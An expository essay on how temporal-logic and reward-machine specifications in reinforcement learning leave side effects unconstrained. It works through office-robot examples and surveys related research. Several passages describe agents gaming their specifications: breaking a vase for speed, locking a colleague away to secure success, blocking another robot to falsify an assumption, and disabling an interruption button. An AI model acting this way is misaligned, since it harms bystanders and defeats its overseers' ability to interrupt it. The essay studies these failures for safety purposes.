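# What temporal-logic and reward-machine task specifications leave open about side effects

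## How a formula or a reward machine defines a task

In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Somebody has to program the rule that assigns the rewards, which is awkward for many tasks because the right reward depends on what happened earlier. For example, a robot delivering coffee to an office should receive a reward on arrival only if it picked up the coffee on the way.

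Researchers have borrowed two notations from computer science to define the tasks that agents are trained to carry out. One is linear temporal logic, a language of formulas about sequences of events, which computer scientists first used to state what concurrent programs must do. The other is the reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and outputs rewards. A formula or reward machine that defines an agent's task is called a specification, and its author writes it in terms of a list of events fixed in advance. The agent's world contains many more things than the list covers, and the agent may change some of them on the way to its goal. A change that the agent causes and the specification did not call for is a side effect, whether or not it does any harm.

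### States, labels and traces

The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of the rewards on successive steps. The reward on step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1), so when γ is below 1, the agent gets a higher return by collecting the same reward sooner.

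A state is usually an assignment of values to variables, which many papers call features. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot problem with six variables. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab each take five values, and four true-or-false variables record whether mail is waiting, whether the robot holds mail, whether a request for coffee is outstanding, and whether the robot holds coffee, giving 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) uses the same kind of model for a robot that has to reach a switch. The state there also records whether each door is open, whether the carpet is clean and where each box stands.

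A specification can refer to these variables indirectly, through a vocabulary that its author picks. The vocabulary is a finite set P of atomic propositions, such as "the robot is at the office", each of them true or false at any given step. A labelling function connects the vocabulary to the environment. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) defines this function as a map L from S × A × S to the subsets of P. It takes the state before a step, the action, and the state after, and returns the set of propositions true at that step, which is called the step's label. The propositions may be variables of the state, or they may come from detectors that pick out some property of it, which helps when the raw state is something like an array of pixels.

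A run of the agent thus leaves behind a sequence of labels, its label trace. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a small worked case on a 12 × 9 grid. The robot starts at cell (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back to the right, and then goes down twice, to the office at (4, 4). The trace is

{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}.

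The first label belongs to the starting state, so four steps give five labels. The robot was at (4, 6) twice and at (4, 5) once, and all three appear in the trace as the empty set.

### Formulas over finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and with operators about time. In its original form it applies to infinite traces. An errand comes to an end, so a variant for finite traces, LTLf, often fits better. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, number the positions of a trace from 0 to *last* and state when a formula is true at position i:

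- X φ ("next φ") is true at i if i is not the last position and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
- G φ ("always φ") is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position.

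Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

The formula ¬office U coffee means that the robot eventually reaches the coffee machine and stays out of the office until then. A robot that avoids both places forever therefore violates the formula. The trace above satisfies it, since coffee is true at position 1 and office is false at position 0.

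Some formulas have different meanings on finite traces than on infinite ones. At the last position, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next position. G φ requires φ to hold only through the end of the trace and places no condition on anything later. G F φ ("again and again φ") and F G φ ("from some point on, always φ") differ on infinite traces, but on finite traces both require only that φ be true at the last position.

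A trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. Because the environment and the policy may both be random, each policy has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of that policy satisfies the formula. If the agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for a satisfying run and 0 for any other, its expected return equals this probability.

### Reward machines and the office gridworld

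*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains its formalism with an office gridworld that many later papers have reused. The robot moves in the four compass directions. It picks up coffee or mail by stepping on a cell with the matching symbol and delivers what it carries by stepping on the office cell. Four more cells bear the letters A to D. Cells marked with an asterisk hold decorations, which the robot breaks if it steps on them. The vocabulary has eight propositions, one per kind of mark, and each is true when the robot stands on a cell with that mark. Eight propositions allow 256 labels (sets of true propositions), but no cell has two marks, so only nine occur: the empty set and the eight sets with one member.

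A reward machine has a finite set U of states, one of them initial, possibly some terminal states, a transition function that maps the current machine state and a label to the next machine state, and a rule for the reward. For the task "deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decoration", two non-terminal states are enough. The machine is in u₀ while the robot still has to fetch the coffee and in u₁ once the robot has it.

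| Machine state | What the label contains | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | terminal | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |

On the five-label trace given earlier, the machine starts in u₀, stays there for the first label, moves to u₁ on {coffee}, stays there for two empty labels, and ends the episode with a reward of 1 on {office}. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends at once without reward. No row of the table contains a negative number, so the only penalty for breaking a decoration is losing the reward for a delivery the robot could still have made.

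This is a *simple* reward machine: the machine state and the label together determine the reward, which is a number. A *general* reward machine outputs a reward function over S × A × S in each of its states, and the agent receives the value of that function for the step it has just taken. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the general kind for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot receives a reward of 1000 for every lap between two points and a small penalty on every step, quadratic in the forces it applies to its joints. The labels record which point the robot has reached but not the forces, so a simple machine over those labels cannot base a penalty on them.

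In a general reward machine, the reward may depend on variables outside the vocabulary, but the transitions between machine states depend only on labels. Any ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′) counts as a general reward machine with a single state. Some newer definitions are much stricter. In Parac and colleagues' definition, the reward depends only on which machine state the agent leaves and which it enters.

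### The same task as a formula

In temporal logic the coffee task reads

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration.

The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration requires the robot to be at the coffee machine at some point, to be at the office then or later, and never to be on a decoration. The office visit can coincide with the coffee visit because F includes the present position. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) writes the delivery as F(coffee ∧ X F office), which puts the office at least one step after the coffee. The two versions agree in the gridworld because no cell contains both the coffee machine and the office. *Skill Machines* (2022) uses the same clause, G ¬decoration, in a longer task where the robot delivers both coffee and mail.

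For small cases, a technique called progression shows how to get from the formula to the machine. After each label, progression rewrites the formula into what remains to be done. In the example from *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines*, the label {coffee} turns F(coffee ∧ X F office) into F office. These two formulas correspond to the states u₀ and u₁. The clause G ¬decoration stays unchanged after every label without a decoration and becomes false on the first label with one.

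In their general method, Camacho and colleagues first translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. They then attach rewards to its accepting states, which gives a reward machine. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though existing tools cope well in practice. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still describes the route through an automaton as the standard one. To avoid building such large automata, it proposes training a neural network to predict whether a partial run will go on to satisfy the specification.

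The coffee formula matches the machine in the table only because the episode ends on delivery, so "always" covers the run up to that moment. If the robot kept walking and broke a decoration after the delivery, the formula would be false, but the robot would already have received the reward of 1.

Reward machines can also express some properties that LTLf formulas cannot. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that no LTLf formula can express that a trace has even length. A finite automaton can check this, and so can a reward machine. Neither notation can express a task that requires unlimited counting.

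### Learning over pairs of states

When the environment state is just the robot's position, the coffee task has no reward function in the MDP sense, because the same step into the office earns 1 if the robot has already visited the coffee machine and 0 if it hasn't. Letting the agent's decisions depend on the reward machine's state as well as the robot's position solves this.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment and the machine together form an ordinary MDP. Its state space is S × U, the set of pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state, plus terminal states. When the agent takes action a, s changes according to p(s′ | s, a), as before, and u changes to the machine state that the transition function gives for u and the label L(s, a, s′). Every policy over the pairs has the same expected return in this MDP as in the original problem. For the office grid, 108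 cells times two machine states gives 216 pairs in which the robot still has a decision to make.

Any standard learning algorithm now applies. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. If the step ends the episode, the target is r alone.

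Because the agent knows the machine, it can also learn more from each step. If the robot enters the office before it has any coffee, it earns nothing in u₀, but the agent can work out that the same step would have earned 1 in u₁ and update both estimates. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this learning from counterfactual experiences. They prove that, combined with tabular Q-learning (one stored number per pair and action), it converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. The policy is optimal for the reward that the machine outputs, and the proof does not cover anything that reward leaves out.

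In some recent systems, AI models write the specification. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a large pretrained model to generate both the reward machine and the code of the labelling function from a plain-language task description. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model writes the machine and a vision-language model labels the images. Other work, such as *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), trains a single policy for many formulas so that the agent can carry out LTL tasks it did not encounter in training.

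### The delivery example

Now take the office robot with the coffee task, exactly as in the table, and add a vase. The vase stands on a cell without any mark, and the robot breaks it by walking through. Moves always succeed. From the starting cell the robot has two routes that pick up the coffee, miss every decoration and finish at the office:

- a route of 6 steps, which runs through the cell with the vase;
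- a detour of 8 steps, which leaves the vase intact.

The reward is 1 on delivery and 0 on every other step.

The environment state now has two variables, the robot's position and the condition of the vase, so the MDP distinguishes a world with a broken vase from one with an intact vase. A policy can take the difference into account because it receives the full state. The vocabulary still has the same eight propositions, none of which is about the vase. The condition of the vase is therefore an unmentioned variable, a feature of the world whose value the specification never refers to. The step that breaks the vase gets the empty label, as does a step across bare floor, so both routes satisfy the formula.

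Both routes therefore satisfy the task with probability 1. Without discounting, both also have a return of 1, but with a discount factor below 1, the route through the vase has the higher return. If the same cell had held a decoration instead, the robot would have lost its reward on entering it, and only the detour would have earned a reward.

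## Which differences a specification cannot see

A robot that breaks the vase and one that walks around it both complete the coffee task. Rewording the formula would not help much, because every formula over the same eight propositions takes only labels as input.

Suppose a run passes through the states and actions s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, aₙ, sₙ. Its label trace is σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ, where σ₀ is the label of the starting state and σₜ = L(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, sₜ). If two runs have the same label trace, then:

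- every LTLf formula over the vocabulary is true of both runs or false of both;
- every simple reward machine over the vocabulary outputs the same reward on each step of both runs, so the two returns are equal whatever the discount factor.

For formulas, the proof is by induction on their structure. A proposition p is true at position i exactly when p belongs to σᵢ, so the two runs agree on it. Whether ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ is true at i depends only on whether its parts are true at i. X φ depends on φ at i + 1 and on whether i is the last position, and φ U ψ depends on its parts at the positions from i onwards. So if the runs agree on the parts at every position, they agree on the whole formula at every position.

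For reward machines, the proof is by induction on steps. Both runs start in the machine state u₀. If the machine is in the same state u at the same step of both runs, it reads the same label next, so it moves to the same state and outputs the same reward.

The proof uses the environment states only through L, so the result holds even if one run leaves the office intact and the other ends with it burnt down, as long as their labels match at every step. Likewise, if two policies are equally likely to produce each label trace, they have the same satisfaction probability and the same expected return.

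The two routes past the vase need a little care here, since a run of 6 steps and a run of 8 steps cannot have the same label trace. Say that both routes reach the coffee on step 2, that the short one crosses the vase's cell on step 3, and that neither crosses any other marked cell. Now let the robot on the short route waste two steps by going back and forth between the vase's cell and the next one. It enters the office on step 8, and its trace is

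{}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {office},

which is also the trace of the detour. One run leaves a broken vase and the other an intact one, and no formula over the eight propositions is true of one and false of the other. An author could rule out the 6-step run by requiring the robot to stay out of the office for the first seven steps, but the dawdling robot would meet that requirement and still break the vase.

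A side effect goes undetected by the specification only if it leaves the labelled events unchanged. If the shards stopped the robot from reaching the office, {office} would never appear and the run would fail.

### Three places where a variable can drop out

The formula may omit a proposition in the vocabulary, the labelling function may not use a variable in the agent's state, or the agent's model may lack the variable. Who can repair the omission depends on which kind it is.

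The coffee formula omits the proposition for mail. A robot that picks up somebody's mail on the way to the office produces a different label trace from one that doesn't, but the verdict is the same, because the truth of a formula depends only on the propositions in it. Whoever writes the specification can fix this alone, by adding a clause. Toro Icarte and colleagues' second test environment, a box of moving coloured balls, uses the same six propositions for lenient and strict tasks. In "red then green", the agent has to touch a red ball and later a green one, and may touch others in between. In "red strict-then green strict-then blue", touching a ball of any other colour fails the task. Their four office tasks all include the condition "without breaking any decoration". Without it, the robot would not be penalized for breaking decorations, even though each break would still appear in the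 labels.

The author cannot refer to the vase's condition, because the labelling function does not depend on it. Somebody with access to that function has to add a proposition such as "the vase is broken", along with code that detects it. This takes one line in a gridworld, but requires a working detector if the state is a camera image. The author then has to use the new proposition in a clause, or it will have no effect, like the one for mail.

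The agent's own model may also lack the variable, in which case the agent cannot take the side effect into account. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything relevant to speed but omits what happens when the box crosses a rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug.

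An outside party with better sensors can sometimes make up for this. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a "restraining bolt", a separate process with its own features of the world. An authority writes LTLf formulas over those features, and the bolt sends the agent extra rewards and the current state of each formula's automaton, but never the features themselves. In one example, a robot waiter knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are but cannot tell the guests apart. Without the bolt, it learns to bring one item to anybody by the shortest path. The bolt rewards it for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors, which requires information about identity, age and past servings that the robot lacks.

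De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton states alone. However, one step of the proof treats the next features and labels as independent of the hidden features, given the agent's features, the automaton states and the action. This may not hold if, for example, the vase stands in a different place in every episode and the robot has no sensor for it. The robot then cannot plan around the vase, and it loses a reward only after breaking it.

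People can also change the environment instead of the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare learning from feedback, where the agent learns a penalty for side effects, with what they call environment shaping, where a person sees samples of the agent's planned behaviour and then makes small changes to the surroundings, such as rolling up the rug. Unlike environment shaping, learning from feedback requires a state representation rich enough to tell harmful steps from harmless ones.

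Whether the dirty rug counts as a side effect depends on the definition. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) defines a side effect as any change to the state that results from executing a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. "The state" here means the state in the planner's model, so a dirty rug doesn't count if the model leaves out rugs. The paper notes that people usually design such models by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. A later position paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022), replaces "the state" with "the real world", so the rug counts. The real-world definition is better for judging a specification, because under the earlier one a less detailed model would make an agent look safer. But it is very broad. It counts the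 coffee missing from the pot and a door left open as side effects of the delivery, and it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

### After the verdict

A formula can also stop constraining the robot partway through a run. Once the robot has entered the office, F office is true of the trace so far and will remain true of the trace no matter what the robot does next. In terms of progression, the label {office} turns F office into "true".

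Violations can also be final. Breaking one decoration makes G ¬decoration permanently false, so if the run continued, the robot could break every other decoration in the building without changing the verdict.

In practice the episode usually ends at that point. In the combined MDP that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, every reward after a terminal machine state is zero, and their learning algorithm starts a new episode when the machine reaches one. De Giacomo and colleagues reset their training episodes when the automaton reaches a state in which the formula is satisfied, when no continuation could satisfy any formula, or when the agent runs out of allowed actions. An effect that appears only after the reset does not influence what the agent learns.

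A specification can miss effects that occur after the trace ends, even if its vocabulary is perfect. Suppose the robot leaves the coffee machine switched on and the machine catches fire an hour after the delivery. Even if the formula contains G ¬fire, the trace ends at the office and satisfies both the delivery requirement and the prohibition. Extending the episodes by an hour could include the fire, but would make training slower. Whoever writes the specification could instead forbid a condition that already holds at delivery, such as the coffee machine being on, but only after working out that it leads to fires.

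Continuing tasks are less exposed to this. A reward machine does not need terminal states, and the one for HalfCheetah's laps has none, so it keeps producing rewards for as long as the run lasts.

### Whether the formalism is at fault

The label-trace argument holds for a given vocabulary and labelling function, but people can extend both. A critic can therefore object that temporal logic and reward machines have no special difficulty with side effects, and that problems arise because specification writers leave things out.

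This is clearly right for general reward machines, because even a single-state machine can express a reward function that refers to the vase. For the coffee task, suppose the machine keeps its two states and each outputs the reward in the table, minus a penalty c if the vase is intact in s and broken in s′. The dawdling run and the detour still have the same label trace and pass through the same machine states, but without discounting, the detour has a return of 1 and the dawdling run has a return of 1 − c.

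Temporal logic can be extended in a similar way. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective. For each pair, it examines whether one can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. Its version of LTL uses each transition in S × A × S as an atomic proposition, so every transition has its own label. Two runs with different transitions therefore always have different traces, and the label-trace argument no longer shows that any difference in state is hidden from the specification.

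Giving every transition its own proposition makes specifications awkward to write. The office grid has 108 cells, two vase conditions and four actions, so it would need 216 × 4 × 216 = 186,624 propositions instead of eight. A clause that protects the vase has to exclude every transition that breaks it. If the state records only the agent's position and the vase's condition, there are at most four of these, one from each neighbouring cell. Adding ten true-or-false variables that the move doesn't change raises the maximum to 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096. An author would naturally group them all under one name, "the vase breaks", which is an ordinary proposition defined by a labelling function.

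Even then, a formula has a limit that reward machines do not share. It is either true or false of a run, so LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, as Subramani and colleagues show. Most people would rank a delivery that breaks the vase below a clean delivery and above no delivery. A single formula has to treat the delivery that breaks the vase as equal to one of the other two, whereas the machine with the penalty c, for c between 0 and 1, gives the three outcomes returns of 1, 1 − c and 0.

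So the objection refutes any claim that these formalisms force an author to ignore the vase. But the label-trace argument still holds for specifications as people normally write them, with a short vocabulary and numerical rewards that depend on labels. There are good reasons to write them that way. A short list of events makes a task easy to state and reuse, and some tools need specifications in this form. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues' method for computing helpful intermediate rewards from the machine alone works only for simple reward machines.

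Switching to a general machine also doesn't supply the penalty, because whoever writes the machine still has to think of the vase, as with any reward function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes this point about objectives of every kind, using the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. An objective that concentrates on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment." In an ordinary reward function, this indifference comes from whoever writes the function, but in a simple reward machine it may come from someone else, who fixed the vocabulary earlier.

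In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues compare the difficulty to the frame problem, the old AI puzzle of how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The standard answer in planning, used in the STRIPS notation that Klassen and colleagues adopt, is that a proposition keeps its truth value unless the action's description lists a change to it. If a goal omits a proposition, however, the proposition may have either value at the end.

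### Why people write incomplete goals

If the omissions come from people, it matters how they arise. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise are concerned with planners, programs that search a model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The same person has often built the model and written the goal, so the two fitted together. When a program learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may know much less about it. They list six situations in which people might then write incomplete goals, and each has a counterpart in the office:

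- The author doesn't realise that the side effect is possible. Nobody thought about what happens when a robot drives into a vase. Building the model by hand might have forced the question.
- The author misunderstands what a proposition refers to. "Decoration" is true when the robot stands on a decoration's cell, and an author may believe that it also covers knocking one over with an arm.
- The author doesn't know all the propositions available. One for broken vases exists, but the author has never come across it.
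- The vocabulary has no proposition for the side effect, so the author cannot directly prohibit it, even after foreseeing it.
- The model wrongly shows the side effect to be impossible, and the author relies on that. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this could be a simulator with unbreakable vases.
- The author has no training in writing goals and expects the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as a person would who knows without being told not to injure anyone.

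A richer vocabulary fixes only one of the six, the missing proposition, and it may make another more common, because nobody can remember thousands of propositions. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise still see an opportunity in learned models with large vocabularies, because an algorithm could take account of propositions that the specification's author never mentioned, for instance by changing as few of them as possible. They acknowledge that a wrong model is a different problem, because even if the goal prohibited the side effect, a plan that avoids it in the model could still cause it in the real world.

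They expect misplaced trust in common sense to spread as more untrained people use planners and as programs translate ordinary language into goals. ARM-FM already does this translation. Somebody who asks it for coffee never sees the vocabulary, so they have no chance to notice that it has no term for a vase. Such a user means something closer to what Amodei and colleagues say designers should have formalised, the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

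Agents instructed in ordinary language do not reliably supply those constraints either. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 48 computer tasks, first with full instructions and then with the constraints left vague or unstated. The share of runs that completed the task fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that respected the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

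## When an agent is indifferent to a side effect and when it prefers one

The coffee specification permits the robot to break the vase but does not reward breaking it. Whether a trained robot breaks the vase depends on how the reward ranks the policies that satisfy the specification, and on which of those policies the learning algorithm finds. Small changes to the office example can make a side effect raise the robot's reward, leave it unchanged or lower it.

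### Speed

The robot receives a reward of 1 only on delivery. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 6-step route through the vase has a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and the 8-step detour has a return of 0.9⁷ = 0.478. An optimal agent therefore breaks the vase, but only because that route saves two steps. A fixed penalty per step produces the same ranking even without discounting. A large enough penalty for breaking the vase would reverse the ranking.

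*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) builds the preference for speed into the logic. It attaches a discount factor λ to each temporal operator, so that a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The value of F p is λⁿ, where n is the first position at which p is true. The robot enters the office at position 6 on the short route and at position 8 on the detour. With λ = 0.9, the value of the delivery formula F(coffee ∧ F office) is 0.9⁶ = 0.531 on the short route and 0.9⁸ = 0.430 on the detour.

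This kind of discounting can also weaken a prohibition that the specification includes. G q has value 1 − λᵐ if q first fails at position m, and a conjunction has the value of its lowest part. Suppose the robot makes a delivery at position 6 and then breaks a decoration at position 8. The clause G ¬decoration then has value 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.570. This is above the delivery clause's value of 0.531, so the breakage does not lower the value of the whole formula.

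Alur and colleagues use discounting mainly to make learning guarantees possible, rather than to favor speed. Under ordinary LTL, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can change which policy is best, so without extra assumptions no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a bounded amount of experience. Discounting restores such guarantees because it gives the distant future little weight. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) discount every step to favor speed itself, because in practice people often prefer a faster policy, even one with a slightly lower satisfaction probability.

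An agent can give up a large probability of satisfying its task in exchange for a higher return. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe an agent that must visit a goal repeatedly and earns 1 per visit. One action leads with certainty to a goal that the agent can revisit every two steps. Another leads with probability α to a goal that it can revisit on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The discounted returns are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, they are 5.26 and 6, so the agent gives up certain satisfaction for a 60% chance.

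Voloshin and colleagues propose "eventual discounting", which discounts visits to the goal but not the steps between them. Jackermeier and Abate point out that every policy that eventually reaches a one-time goal then gets the same return, however long it takes. The coffee robot therefore goes from preferring to break the vase to being indifferent about it.

### Ties

Without discounting or step costs, both routes are optimal, so the robot could take either one even if learning is proven to converge to an optimal policy. Which one it takes depends on details such as the initial value estimates, the order in which the program compares tied actions, and what the robot happens to experience early in training. Early experience probably favours the vase route because it is shorter. A robot that picks among four moves at random follows a given 6-step route with probability 1 in 4,096 and a given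 8-step route with probability 1 in 65,536.

In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) audited trained agents for clauses that had no effect. The undiscounted experiments also show how agents break ties between equally rewarded behaviors. In an office task where the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, all 300 policies satisfied the formula with certainty and earned the same return, but they split roughly evenly between the two orders.

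The split was less even in FrozenLake, a standard gridworld, where two equally long paths led to the goal and one crossed an optional square. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula avoided that square an average of 23.7 percentage points more often than comparable agents did. Agents that also received intermediate rewards for progress avoided it 16.5 points less often. Bacchiani proves that these intermediate rewards leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. A designer who adds them to speed up training may therefore be unknowingly choosing whether the agent learns a policy that breaks something.

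Without a discount, once the robot has the coffee, every move that keeps a delivery possible has an optimal value of 1, including a move into a wall. A robot that picks any action with the highest value could therefore keep bumping into the wall forever. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for tasks without a time limit and solve it with policies that depend on the agent's history. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends a discount factor below 1 because learning may otherwise settle on a policy that isn't optimal. It proves that, with a factor close enough to 1, an optimal policy also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Both coffee routes satisfy the formula with certainty, so this guarantee doesn't favour either one. If the designer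 discounts every step even slightly, the vase route again has the higher value.

Designers can also deliberately add a second criterion to break ties between policies that satisfy the formula. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) first guarantees that the policy satisfies the formula and then minimises the average cost between visits to a chosen location. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a separate discounted reward to choose among policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. If the second criterion minimises time or energy, the robot breaks the vase. To spare the vase, the criterion has to refer to the vase or to changes in general.

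### Reliability

A side effect can also make success more likely. Suppose the robot has to carry the coffee down a corridor, and with probability 0.1 a colleague blocks the corridor and the delivery fails. The robot can prevent this by first locking the colleague in a room. No proposition describes the lock or the colleague, so the specification does not penalize the locking. Locking the colleague in raises the probability of satisfying the specification from 0.9 to 1, so even an undiscounted agent strictly prefers to do it.

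If locking takes time, discounting favors not locking. The table below assumes that delivery takes 8 steps without locking and 12 with it, and includes the two vase routes for comparison.

| Behaviour | Steps | Satisfaction probability | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the vase | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.590 |
| Go around the vase | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.478 |
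| Leave the colleague free | 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.839 | 0.430 |
| Lock the colleague in | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.314 |

With γ = 0.9, the robot breaks the vase but doesn't lock the colleague in. With γ = 0.99, it does both, and it locks the colleague in for any γ above about 0.974. With γ = 1, it still locks the colleague in but is indifferent about the vase. No discount factor in this example gives the robot a reason to avoid both side effects. Without discounting or step penalties, the robot would lock the door even to raise its chance of success from 0.9999 to 1, because the extra steps don't reduce its reward.

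A similar case comes from formal synthesis, in which tools compute a strategy directly from a formula, without any learning. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that has to keep visiting two corners of a six-cell maze while another robot has to keep visiting the other two. The specification requires the first robot to keep reaching its corners only if the second keeps reaching its own. A tool called slugs returned a strategy in which the first robot enters one of the second robot's corners and stays there. Because the second robot can no longer reach that corner, the condition is false and the specification is satisfied.

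Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. Unlike the office robot, the maze robot gives up its own errand and satisfies the formula by making an assumption false. The specification mentions the other robot, but only in that assumption. Majumdar and colleagues therefore require that it always remain possible for the other robot to reach its corners. They show that this requirement isn't a property of single traces, so the specification's author can't add it to the formula as another clause.

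Learning agents also remove obstacles of this kind when doing so increases their reward. In a gridworld port by Bacchiani, 47 of 50 agents trained only on the task reward disabled a button-controlled interruption.

### Variables that the task still needs

Sometimes the robot protects an unmentioned variable because the rest of its task depends on that variable. Suppose it has to fetch two parcels, one at a time, from the far side of a stream, which takes four crossings of the only bridge. A careful crossing takes 3 steps. A fast crossing takes 1 step, but the bridge collapses behind the robot. The specification mentions the parcels but not the bridge, and the robot earns 1 when it brings back the second parcel.

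If the bridge collapses on any of the first three crossings, the robot cannot finish and receives no reward. Four careful crossings take 12 steps and, with γ = 0.9, give a return of 0.9¹¹ = 0.314. Three careful crossings followed by a fast one take 10 steps and give a return of 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The optimal robot therefore crosses carefully three times and destroys the bridge on the last crossing.

The protection lasts only while the variable affects future labels and those labels can still change the reward. If the robot could produce the same label traces with the same probabilities whether or not the bridge stood, destroying the bridge would not reduce its expected reward. This would be true from the start if a second bridge nearby were just as quick to cross. The protection also covers only what the robot needs, so the robot has a reason to keep the bridge strong enough to carry it, but no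 reason to keep the railings.

Continuing tasks also protect the bridge if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every crossing, without end. Careful crossings return γ² + γ⁵ + γ⁸ + … = γ²/(1 − γ³), while a fast crossing returns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, careful crossings return 2.99, so the robot leaves the bridge intact. With γ = 0.5, they return only 0.286, so it destroys the bridge. The two returns are equal at about γ = 0.755.

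The protection also depends on the learning algorithm. One method from Toro Icarte and colleagues splits the task into options, smaller policies that each bring about one transition of the reward machine. They note that each option makes its transition as quickly as possible, regardless of what happens afterwards. In the office, such an agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even if this lengthens the whole trip. At the stream, an option trained only to reach the first parcel would cross quickly and leave the robot stranded. Jackermeier and Abate criticise many current LTL methods for the same short-sightedness.

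*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) measures the harm an agent can do by keeping something it no longer needs. The agent loses 1 point per step and has to collect wood and a hammer, use the only key to enter a factory, make a box and leave. A second agent has the same task. The first agent needs the key to make its box but has no use for it afterwards. When it optimised only its own reward, it left with the key and scored −24, saving one step over returning the key on the way, which would have scored −25. The second agent's score fell from −33 to −123. The experiment used an ordinary reward with a step penalty, not a reward machine, but a reward machine that penalised each step would create the same incentive.

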